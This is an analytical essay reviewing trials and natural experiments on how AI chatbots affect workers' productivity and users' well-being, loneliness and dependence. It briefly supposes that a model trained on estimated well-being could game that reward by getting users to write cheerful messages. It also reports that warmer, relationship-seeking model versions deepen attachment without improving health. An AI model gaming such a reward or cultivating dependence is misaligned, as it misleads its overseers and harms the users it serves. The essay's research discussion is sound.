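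Some of the benefit may reach workers as free time. According to *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), workers mostly use the time they save for leisure on the job and a different mix of tasks, and produce little more. Workers who save more time tend to be more satisfied with their jobs even when their output is flat, a gain that productivity figures would miss. But relatively few workers reported a clear improvement once the study counted both their time and the kind of work they did. AI can make a job easier but duller if it takes over the part the worker enjoyed. These findings are associations, so they are weaker evidence than a trial that randomized access to AI and then asked both groups about their work.

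Alibaba surveyed its agents five months after the experiment. About two thirds agreed that the assistant made their work easier, among high and low performers alike. Of the high performers, 61% also said that it improved the quality of their service, although the best agents' ratings had fallen in the trial. The survey had no control group. About a fifth of its respondents had worked for more than two years, which is hard to reconcile with a trial limited to agents in their first year, so the two results may describe partly different people. Alibaba could easily have put the same questions to both groups while the experiment was running.

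None of these trials tested what workers could do after the AI was taken away. Ni and colleagues leave long-run learning and loss of skill to future research. An employer could measure both by switching the assistant off on a random day each month and comparing agents who had used it with agents who hadn't. The results would matter more to workers than to the firm, because workers who change jobs take their skills with them but lose the assistant.

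Job security is harder to study with field experiments. If a company learns from a trial that it needs fewer agents, it may dismiss people from both groups. Comparing the groups would then show no effect on employment, however many people had lost their jobs.

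## Trials of personal advice and companionship

Many people ask chatbots about their health, careers and relationships, or talk to them for company. The main potential benefit is greater well-being, so researchers can measure the benefit itself instead of a surrogate such as a clinical note. They use questionnaires such as the WHO-5, on which people rate how often they have felt cheerful, calm or rested in the past two weeks.

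The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran one of the largest such trials in July 2025. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. They filled in the same questionnaires before the conversation, right after it, and two to three weeks later.

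The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions. In eight, people discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These eight covered every combination of three instructions to the model: whether to stress safety, whether to give concrete or general advice, and whether to use the person's own details. In the ninth, the control, people talked about hobbies and interests.

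At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice. They were about as likely to follow it when the stakes were high as when they were low. Of the three instructions, only the one about personal details made a clear difference, raising the share who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%.

Harmful advice was rare. A second AI model checked each message before the participant saw it, and GPT-4o had to replace any that the checker flagged. The researchers reviewed the flagged messages and judged 0.09% of all messages to be potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. This is reassuring about GPT-4o's advice on everyday problems, but ordinary users don't have that filter. The experts whose ratings trained the checker also agreed with each other only a little more than chance, so safe and harmful advice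 can be hard to tell apart.

Despite this advice-taking, well-being ended no higher in the advice groups than in the control group, who had chatted about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues combined the questionnaires into a single score, in units of roughly one standard deviation. Right after the conversation, the advice groups scored 0.09 lower than the control group. At the follow-up they scored 0.02 lower, with a 95% interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher. Around 6–8% of people had become clearly more depressed or anxious, at much the same rate in every condition.

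### What the chat about hobbies isolates

The hobby group is an active control. Its members also spent 20 minutes with the same friendly, attentive model, so the comparison isolates the effect of discussing a personal problem and getting advice on it. If the control group had done nothing, an improvement from pleasant conversation could have been mistaken for a benefit of the advice.

A limitation of this design is that every participant talked to a chatbot. The difference between the groups would be zero whether both conversations raised well-being by 0.10 or both lowered it by 0.10. Well-being had returned to about its starting level by the follow-up, but nobody knows where it would have been if people had not talked to a chatbot. The trial therefore does not establish the claim in the paper's title that the advice "does not improve their well-being".

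The control group's hobby chatbot also gave advice, making about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, and 59.5% of people in that group said they had followed its advice. Someone who joined a choir on the chatbot's suggestion may well have gained as much as someone who took advice about a difficult boss. In both groups, people who followed advice reported larger improvements in well-being than those who didn't. But the trial did not randomize who followed advice, and people who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better.

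Twenty minutes is also a small dose. A single talk with a wise friend might not raise someone's well-being score three weeks later, but they would still be right to value it. It might have led them to write a better job application or make a doctor's appointment they had been putting off, and a well-being questionnaire might not capture either.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In a trial of longer use, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for about five minutes a day over four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and a type of topic (personal, non-personal or anything they liked). OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the main outcomes as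 loneliness, time spent socializing, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

None of the randomized differences significantly affected these outcomes, but people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on them, whichever group they were in.

The trial can't show that heavy use caused worse loneliness, because it randomized the voice and the topic but not the number of minutes. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. Adjusting for how lonely they were at the start solves only part of the problem. A man whose partner leaves him in the second week becomes lonelier and also has more to talk about, so the data would show heavy use followed by worse loneliness even if the chatbot had helped him a little. To test the effect of heavy use, researchers would have to randomize it, for example by asking some people to chat for five minutes a day and others for an hour. The trial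 also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT for a month makes people more or less lonely.

A later analysis of the same experiment, Shi, Fang and colleagues' *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026), did find a difference between the randomized groups. Participants said before and after the month whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those assigned to personal topics, the preference for humans fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those assigned to non-personal topics, neither changed much. Shi and colleagues conclude that ordinary use of a general chatbot can gradually draw people away from human support.

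This contrast has better causal support than the correlation with heavy use because participants were assigned topics at random. The shift isn't necessarily bad for people. Someone who has found that a chatbot listens well has learned something true, and may want to discuss some of her worries with it without seeing her friends any less. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a stated preference may not match behavior, and in the main analysis the assigned topic had no significant effect on socializing.

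### A stranger, a diary or an ordinary month

A test of whether a chatbot can replace human company needs a comparison group that gets human company. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, recruited 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, some texted daily with a supportive chatbot, some texted with a randomly chosen fellow first-year, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. According to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in each of the other two groups.

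The chatbot expressed more empathy than the human partners did. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that it also left students in a less negative mood than journaling did. But it did not make them less lonely. Li suggests that reciprocity was missing, because people have no chance to give something back to a chatbot. A simpler explanation is that a fellow student on the same campus might become a friend, or someone to sit with in a lecture. The result fits both explanations.

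The similar results for the chatbot and the journal are weaker evidence. With about 99 students in each group and no adjustment for starting scores, a confidence interval would extend about 0.28 SD to either side, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm. The comparison with a human partner is also less relevant to someone who has nobody to text.

A much larger French trial compared talking to an AI with carrying on as usual, a comparison missing from the British trial. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half continued their normal lives, including any use of AI. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, a report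 for Fortune magazine.

People in the AI group found the conversations pleasant, but at the end of the month they were lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed than the control group, and they ate more dinners alone. This is the best evidence so far that being asked to confide in a chatbot every day makes people worse off on average.

A statistically significant worsening could still be small, because a trial this large can detect very small effects. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), lists a planned sample of 8,000 people completing both surveys. With equal groups, the standard error would be $2/\sqrt{8000} \approx 0.022$ SD, so a difference of about 0.044 SD would be statistically significant. The loneliness scale adds up three answers, each scored from 1 to 3. If the total has a standard deviation of 2 points, 0.044 SD is equivalent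 to one person in eleven changing a single answer by one step. An effect of that size would matter across a population, but few individuals would notice it.

The instruction to talk about personal matters every day may also have caused some of the harm by itself. Fréget told Fortune that an AI conversation may in some cases prolong rumination and leave a person less inclined to go out or call somebody. Keeping a diary might have the same effect, and a third group who wrote about their problems every day would have shown whether the AI caused the harm. The result also comes from people whom researchers told to confide in a chatbot. People who choose to do so when upset may benefit more or be at greater risk.

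### Liking it less and wanting it more

The chatbot's warmth might also matter. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested this with five versions of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They created the versions by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations, or subtracting it, as the model generated replies. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of the versions, and separately to emotional or political topics. Participants talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

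| Outcome | Relationship-seeking versions compared with relationship-avoiding ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was, first session (0–100) | +11 |
| How engaging the model was, twentieth session (0–100) | +4 |
| Mood after a conversation (points) | +2.5 |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD (-0.05 to 0.05) |
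| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (-0.02 to 0.10) |

The warm versions' appeal and their effect on mood both wore off. But people who used them became more attached and wanted more AI companionship in future, with no measurable gain in health. A trial that measured only whether people wanted to continue would have favored the warm versions. The immediate ratings that developers use to train models would also have favored them, because their advantage was largest in the first session.

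Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as liking their model less over the month while becoming sadder about parting from it. They estimate that giving people a warm version instead of a cold one raises this share by about 4 percentage points, or one additional person in every 23. They describe the pattern as a signal of "dependency formation", which is a strong term for a trend in a month of ratings. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people were about to lose the model.

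People assigned to emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to political ones, by 0.06 SD (0.01 to 0.11). As with the chat about hobbies, this comparison can't show whether the emotional conversations did harm or the political ones did good. To find out, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with another 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once. Relative to them, a month of emotional conversations made no difference (0.01 SD, from -0.04 to 0.07), while political conversations seemed to help. The published figures for politics must contain an error, since the estimate of 0.09 SD is almost at the bottom of its interval of 0.08 to 0.25. People also weren't randomly assigned to talk once or for a month, so this evidence is weaker than the rest of the trial.

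The finding on emotional conversations does not necessarily contradict the French finding. The interval for emotional conversations includes losses of up to 0.04 SD, and the French trial was large enough to detect a loss of about that size.

### When mood and well-being disagree

Some earlier results were much more favorable to chatbots. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion, day after day for a week. They measured loneliness right after each session, whereas Li and colleagues asked about it after two weeks and found no such benefit.

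Both findings can be true. Suppose a chat improves someone's mood by 2.5 points out of 100 for an hour. Averaged over 16 waking hours, the gain is less than 0.2 points, far too small for a later questionnaire to detect. If a person's interests depend on how her life feels, that slightly better hour is still a benefit, but a tiny one that a few lonelier dinners could easily cancel out.

Mood measured right after a conversation can also make the conversation look worse than it later proves. In the UK trial, people felt worse right after discussing a personal problem than after chatting about hobbies, but the difference was gone weeks later. A company that chose between the two kinds of conversation by how people felt at the end would steer them away from discussing their problems, for no lasting gain. When immediate and later measures conflict, the later one should usually count for more, because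 it covers days or weeks of a person's life instead of a few minutes. The main exception is someone in acute distress, for whom getting through the next hour may matter most.

Participants know whether they have been talking to a chatbot, so in later questionnaires they may give the answers they think the researchers expect. Actions are harder to fake. Kirk and colleagues let participants say goodbye to their model at the end, which took time, and 44% did so. The French researchers asked about meals and meetings with friends. These are still self-reports, but people can probably count meals more easily than they can rate their own isolation.

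Even the choice of scale can change the answer, so seeing only one analysis can mislead readers about how clear the evidence is. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict how connected they later felt.

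### Effects over a year, and on people in crisis

These trials lasted four weeks at most. The UK and MIT trials used GPT-4o and the steering experiment used Llama 3.1, both models from 2024. Participants in the French trial picked their own tools in early 2026, so its results probably apply better to recent systems. Newer models may give better advice, but they may also be harder to stop using. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming more relationship-seeking, and that the typical 2025 model was approaching the moderately warm level that produced the most attachment.

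Observational studies cover longer periods. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to fictional characters and artificial partners, and 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier users tended to remain so, and heavy users at the second survey spent less time with people and had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that AI companions displace human contact.

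This may be true, and it would fit the lonely dinners in France. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so people who had lost touch with their friends for other reasons may have turned to chatbots afterward. Engagement at the start had no significant direct association with well-being a year later. The indirect association, through continued use, was small, with one standard deviation more engagement at the start corresponding to well-being about 0.02 to 0.03 SD lower. 63% of the original participants never took the second survey, which could bias the result in either direction.

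The trials include few of the people there is most reason to worry about. Luettgau and colleagues chose a single, structured conversation with members of the general public partly for ethical reasons, and they warn against applying their results to vulnerable people who talk to a chatbot over long periods. The most serious reported cases involve such people. Shi and colleagues cite the testimony of a family whose 16-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

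As in the Kenyan clinics, harms this severe are probably too rare for trials of this size to detect, but one case per 10,000 users would still mean 100,000 cases among a billion. To study these harms, researchers need to monitor very many users or recruit people at high risk under close clinical supervision.

### Proposals for measuring effects over time

*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from researchers mostly at Google, describes what such monitoring might involve. It argues that developers should treat the model as an intervention and measure its effects on people, using scales that psychologists have validated for loneliness, attachment, mental effort and well-being. It also calls for researchers to collect conversations that span months, pair them with these measurements, and develop methods for using the results to change the models.

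Their main example is a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. She may be curious about the subject if the mentions all come in one conversation, but in trouble if they come once a week for ten weeks. The amount of text can be the same in both cases, so a safety check that reads one conversation at a time would miss the difference.

No single source of data is enough, in their view. Randomized trials can isolate a cause, but they are short, people drop out, and participants who know they are being recorded may behave differently. Logs of ordinary use are realistic and can cover years, but they don't show what caused a change, and companies own most of them. Simulated users would let researchers study dangerous situations without exposing anyone to them, but the simulations tend to drift into unrealistic behavior over long periods and can't reveal risks absent from their training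 data.

Few people would fill in a questionnaire every week for years, so Mitchell and colleagues also discuss having software estimate a person's score from what they write. They acknowledge that a user who never mentions being lonely may still be lonely, and that a method that works in one culture may fail in another. People would also have to accept software that monitors their private conversations for signs of illness.

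The boldest proposal is to use these estimates in training to reward models for good effects on users over months, rather than for replies that people like immediately. This would address the problem Kirk and colleagues found, that first impressions favor the warm versions. But a model rewarded for estimated well-being could learn to get users to write cheerful messages without improving their lives. Developers could guard against this by regularly comparing the estimates with outcomes the model can't influence through the wording of a chat, such as how often users see their friends.

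Better tracking doesn't replace a control group either, because a record of increasingly gloomy messages can't show how the user would have done without the chatbot. Mitchell and colleagues cite OpenAI's paper on the MIT experiment as evidence that chatbots can increase loneliness, but the experiment's randomized comparisons showed no significant effect. A company could combine tracking with a control group by randomly giving some consenting users a less relationship-seeking version for a year and sending everyone the same short questionnaire every few months.

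## Natural experiments, staggered rollouts and what people would pay

Most companies introduce AI without randomizing who gets it. They give it to one office before another. Sometimes a regulator cuts off a whole country's access. Economists call these events natural experiments or quasi-experiments, and often analyze them with *difference-in-differences*.

Suppose a company gives an AI assistant to its support staff in Leeds but not to those in Cardiff, and counts how many customer problems each person solves per hour.

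| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds (gets AI) | 2.0 | 2.6 | +0.6 |
| Cardiff (no AI) | 1.6 | 1.8 | +0.2 |

After the change, Leeds is 0.8 ahead, but it was already 0.4 ahead before anyone had the AI. Leeds also improved by 0.6, but Cardiff improved by 0.2 without AI, perhaps because the company fixed a bug in its product. Subtracting one change from the other deals with both problems:

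$$(2.6 - 2.0) - (1.8 - 1.6) = 0.4.$$

The method assumes that without the AI, Leeds would have improved by the same 0.2 as Cardiff, which economists call the *parallel trends* assumption. The offices can start at different levels, as long as they would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't check this directly, because they never see what Leeds would have done without the AI. They can check whether the offices moved together in earlier months, which makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove it. If Leeds had just hired a lot of beginners and would have improved by 0.5 without the AI as they learned, the AI's true effect would be only 0.1, and the method's estimate of 0.4 would be four times too large.

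### A call center that ran out of training slots

The best-known study of this kind is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023). It followed 5,172 customer-support agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large business-software company. The company gradually introduced an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested replies. Agents could edit or ignore the suggestions.

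Most of the rollout took place in late 2020 and early 2021. Only two people ran the training sessions, and the company had budgeted for a fixed number of licenses. Managers also sent members of the same team to different sessions so someone was always free to answer customers. The date an agent got the AI therefore depended partly on scheduling, which makes parallel trends more plausible. But managers chose who went, and the agents who got the AI had already been solving more problems per hour than those who never got it (2.0 against 1.7). Difference-in-differences accounts for that initial difference, but not for the possibility that managers picked agents who were improving faster.

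Access to the assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average and by 30% among less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience who used the AI did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The best agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

At Alibaba, where access to an assistant was randomly assigned, agents who had one finished chats only 1.1% faster. Alibaba's agents mostly applied fixed refund rules in chats of about eight minutes, while agents in the rollout study spent about 40 minutes diagnosing a software problem, which left more room for good advice. Some of the gap between the two results could also come from bias in the rollout study, and the results alone can't separate these explanations.

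Technical faults sometimes caused outages of the assistant, which made it possible to measure how agents performed without it. Most workplace trials don't include such a test. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that agents were still more productive during outages than they had been before they got the AI, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. This is good evidence that some of them had learned from it, but it is less clear how much, because agents who follow advice closely may also try hardest to improve. The outages were also too short to show whether the skill would last through a year without the AI.

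The agents seem to have benefited in other ways too. Customers were more polite to them and asked to speak to a supervisor less often, and fewer new agents quit. Quitting is a useful measure because it reflects what people think of the whole job, including parts a researcher might forget to ask about. The study has no data on wages, so it can't show whether agents were paid more for their extra output.

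### Two days without ChatGPT in Italy

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from April 1, 2023 until late April. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) uses the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It compares users in Italy with users in Austria, France and Spain, more than 36,000 people in all.

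Output rose among less experienced users after the ban, though it should have fallen if ChatGPT had been helping these programmers. In the first two working days of the ban, their chance of producing anything on a given day went up by 2.4 percentage points, or about 10%, relative to the other countries. They also wrote more lines of code, and measures of quality improved. Experienced users' overall output didn't change, though over a longer period they closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests), which suggests they had been using ChatGPT for debugging.

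Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down with faulty code they couldn't easily fix. This is plausible for a chatbot in early 2023, and METR's trial found that even experts could lose time this way. But the effect is suspiciously large, because the 10% is an average over all less experienced users, whether or not they used ChatGPT. If a third of them had been relying on it, the ban would have had to raise their activity by about 30% within two days.

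Holidays could also have distorted the comparison, because Easter fell on April 9 that year. If people in Spain or Austria started their holidays earlier than people in Italy, the Italians would have looked more productive. Kreitmeir and Raschky looked for seasonal effects by studying actions that ChatGPT doesn't help with, such as making a project public, and concluded that such effects were unlikely to explain the result. Experienced users' output also stayed level, though holidays would presumably have affected them too. Still, the increase peaked two days into the ban and then shrank, so it is weak evidence about how a chatbot affects someone's work over a year. It may have shrunk because Italians found ways around the ban. The researchers found tentative signs of more people using VPNs, which hide a user's location.

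Other evidence from programming supports the finding that beginners gain least. A 2026 study by Daniotti, Neffke and others, described in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, estimated that AI had raised programmers' output by 3.6% by the end of 2024. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37% of their code and experienced ones for 27%, but only the experienced ones became more productive. This result and the call-center result fit the contrast between Alibaba and the Kenyan businesses, where weaker workers gained when they could simply send the AI's suggestion and lost when they had to judge it.

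### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

Natural experiments are especially attractive for studying lost skills, since few people would volunteer for a trial that might make them worse at their job. Much of the current worry started with *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centers introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers measured how often 19 experienced endoscopists found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, when they worked without the AI.

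| Period | AI on screen? | Colonoscopies | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided adenoma detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the AI caused this, it is a serious side effect, because patients whose endoscopists find more adenomas are less likely to get cancer later.

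But this is only the first half of a difference-in-differences. All four centers introduced the AI, so the study has no comparison group, and anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. For example, Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022. This freed up appointments, and the centers took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, and the endoscopists may have been more rushed. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Adjusting for patients' age and sex left the result almost unchanged, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

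The bottom row of the table gives another reason for doubt. In randomized trials, software like this raises detection by about 8 percentage points. In Poland, endoscopists with the AI on screen found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than before they ever used it. This could happen if the later patients had fewer adenomas. The endoscopists could also have become too careless for the AI to make up for it, but that seems unlikely within three months for people with an average of 27 years' experience. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, made a similar point to the Science Media Centre Spain in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggesting that the doctors might have changed their habits rather than lost their skill.

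Budzyń and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same row, that randomized trials can overstate the benefit of AI. In these trials, the same endoscopists often work with the AI on some days and without it on others. If using the AI makes them worse on the days without it, the control group's results are too low, and the trial can find a benefit while missing the harm from introducing the AI. In Poland, the AI group did 2.9 points better than the control group, a gap that could be due to chance, even though both groups did worse than before.

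Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no loss of skill after a period of using AI in a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three periods, and inexperienced ones in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first period and the last.

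The Norwegian result is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish one. The confidence interval for experienced endoscopists includes a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The Norwegian study had no comparison group either, and the beginners gained well over a year of practice between the first period and the last, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues also removed the AI permanently, while the Polish centers kept switching it on and off. They suggest that endoscopists may get worse while they expect the AI's help and recover once it is gone.

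A better study would include centers that introduced the AI a year later. If detection also fell at those centers in early 2022, the cause would be the patients or the workload. If it fell only where endoscopists had used the AI, the case for deskilling would be much stronger. The worry that AI makes endoscopists worse is reasonable, but for now only one ambiguous study supports it.

### When early users serve as the control group

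Staggered rollouts have a less obvious problem. Suppose AI raises a programmer's output by one task in the first month and by three tasks in the second, as she learns to use it. Anna starts using AI in February and Ben in March.

| | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Ben | 10 | 10 | 11 |

From February to March, Ben gains one task and Anna gains two. An analyst who uses Anna as Ben's control group would conclude that AI reduced Ben's output by one task, although it helped both. Econometricians can now compare each new user only with people who haven't started using the tool. But once nearly everyone has adopted it, few people are left for that comparison.

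He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, ran into this difficulty at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a target of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per engineer within a year, with the help of AI. The researchers had records for 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target, but the estimated effect of AI depends heavily on the comparison:

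| Comparison | Increase in pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 with April 2026 | 109% |
| Each developer before and after adopting AI | 42% |
| The same, relative to colleagues in the same month | 22% |
| The same, relative only to colleagues who had not yet adopted | 14% or 18%, depending on the method |

The 109% describes the end of the period and the other figures are averages since adoption, so we would expect some difference if the gains grow over time. Neither estimate in the bottom row is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods are too pessimistic because they attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to calendar time rather than to AI. They prefer an estimate of 46% at the level of use in April 2026, made up of a jump of about 12% when a developer starts using AI and a further gain as she uses it more. But productive developers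 also generate more AI-written code, which may explain some of the further gain. AI probably did raise output at this company, but estimates of the increase range from modest to very large.

It is unclear whether the developers were better off, since they were active on about one more day a month than before and the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

### Where the gain stops

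The extra code at this company also doubled each reviewer's load, because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But code that works today and is hard to maintain would not raise that share for some time.

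*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traces the gain beyond the code developers write to the software other people use, with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Developers who seem not to use AI make a poor control group because many use it privately, and METR had found that developers no longer wanted to work without it. Demirer and colleagues therefore matched each new user of an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week one year earlier. The estimates below are for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

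| Measure | Output with AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI led programmers to write 17 times as many lines of code but make only 30% more releases, so a company that measured productivity by lines of code would greatly overstate the gain. The estimates could be too high if people tend to adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project. The researchers tried to prevent this by matching developers who were equally active at the time. Their estimate for autocomplete alone, about 40% more commits, is also within the range of the earlier randomized coding trials, although those trials measured completed tasks (6% to 46% more).

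They explain the shrinking gain with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the stage before with human work, such as reviewing and testing. The two are hard to substitute for each other. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which is zero if the inputs are useless except in fixed proportions and grows as one can more easily replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25. If code ($C$) and human review ($H$) both start at 1 and matter equally, finished output is then

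$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

With the equal weights used here for illustration, doubling the amount of code while review stays the same raises output by 21%. Even an infinite amount of code would raise it by only 26%, because the $C$ term disappears and the $H$ term remains. If this is right, better code generators alone will do little to improve the final product, but an AI that could take over the reviewing might improve it a lot.

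Even releases are only a surrogate outcome for the people who use software. Demirer and colleagues therefore looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in some stores and hardly at all in one. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise, and a larger share of them attracted almost no users. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. These trends have no control group and leave out software that companies build for themselves, but they show no sign that a 180% increase in commits had made ordinary app users better off by the spring of 2026.

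### What people would accept to give up chatbots

Researchers can also ask people directly what a product is worth to them. *Consumer surplus* is the value people place on a product beyond what they pay for it. Economists measure a current chatbot user's surplus by her *willingness to accept*, the smallest payment for which she would give up the chatbot.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, put this question to 1,908 American users of AI in March 2026. They asked each person whether she would give up ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and all similar tools for a month in exchange for a certain sum. The sum was one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, which the researchers picked at random for each person. A yes or no to a single offer says little about one person, but the answers together trace a curve. The researchers modeled the chance that someone accepts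 an offer of $p$ dollars as

$$A(p) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta \ln p)}}.$$

The median is the offer that half of users would accept, which is $e^{-\alpha/\beta}$. The mean is the area under the curve of people who refuse:

$$\text{mean} = \int_0^{500} \left[1 - A(p)\right] dp.$$

The area gives the mean because someone who would accept no less than $50 refuses every offer below that and so adds $50 to the total. The median was about $11.40 a month and the mean was $124.50.

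The mean is so far above the median because a few people value chatbots very highly. If five users would give them up for $1, $5, $11, $105 and $500, the median is $11, the mean is about $124, and the last user accounts for four fifths of the total. In the survey, regular users valued the tools much more than occasional users did, and people who used them for work valued them more than people who didn't.

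To get a national figure, Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiplied the mean by 115 million users and by 12 months:

$$124.50 \times 115.3 \text{ million} \times 12 \approx \$172 \text{ billion a year}.$$

If every user had the median valuation, the total would be about $16 billion. The mean is the right basis for a total, because a total should include the benefits to heavy users. But we can learn almost nothing from it about the typical user, who would give up every chatbot for a month for less than the price of many restaurant meals.

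The mean also depends on the decision to stop the offers at $500. About 12% of respondents refused even that amount, but the calculation treats them as if they would accept it, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their total conservative. Based on the published mean and median, extending the fitted curve to $1,000 would raise the mean to roughly $200, but the survey has no data above $500 to support that extension. The national total, unlike the median, therefore depends partly on the $500 cutoff.

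Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and people often answer differently when no money changes hands. This could bias any one person's figure in either direction, but a bias that stays the same from year to year matters less for measuring changes over time. The mean had been $98 in July 2025. A later update, Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the total at $183 billion for July 2026. All of the growth since March had come from new users, and the average valuation had fallen slightly.

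### Paying people to leave Facebook

A high price is good evidence of benefit if a person's life goes better when she gets what she wants. The most famous test of whether it is also evidence of greater well-being used Facebook. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) asked 2,743 American users how much they would need to be paid to stay off the site for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Among those who named a price below $102, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group to stay off and kept the rest as a control group.

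The people who left gained about an hour a day. They spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. Although they had demanded money to leave, they reported slightly higher well-being than the control group at the end of the month, by about 0.09 SD.

If the same is true of chatbots, a good deal of the $172 billion could come from use that people would be happier without. The warm versions of Llama give some reason to worry about this, since they made people want more AI companionship without improving their emotional health. That stronger attachment would appear as a larger benefit in a survey of willingness to accept.

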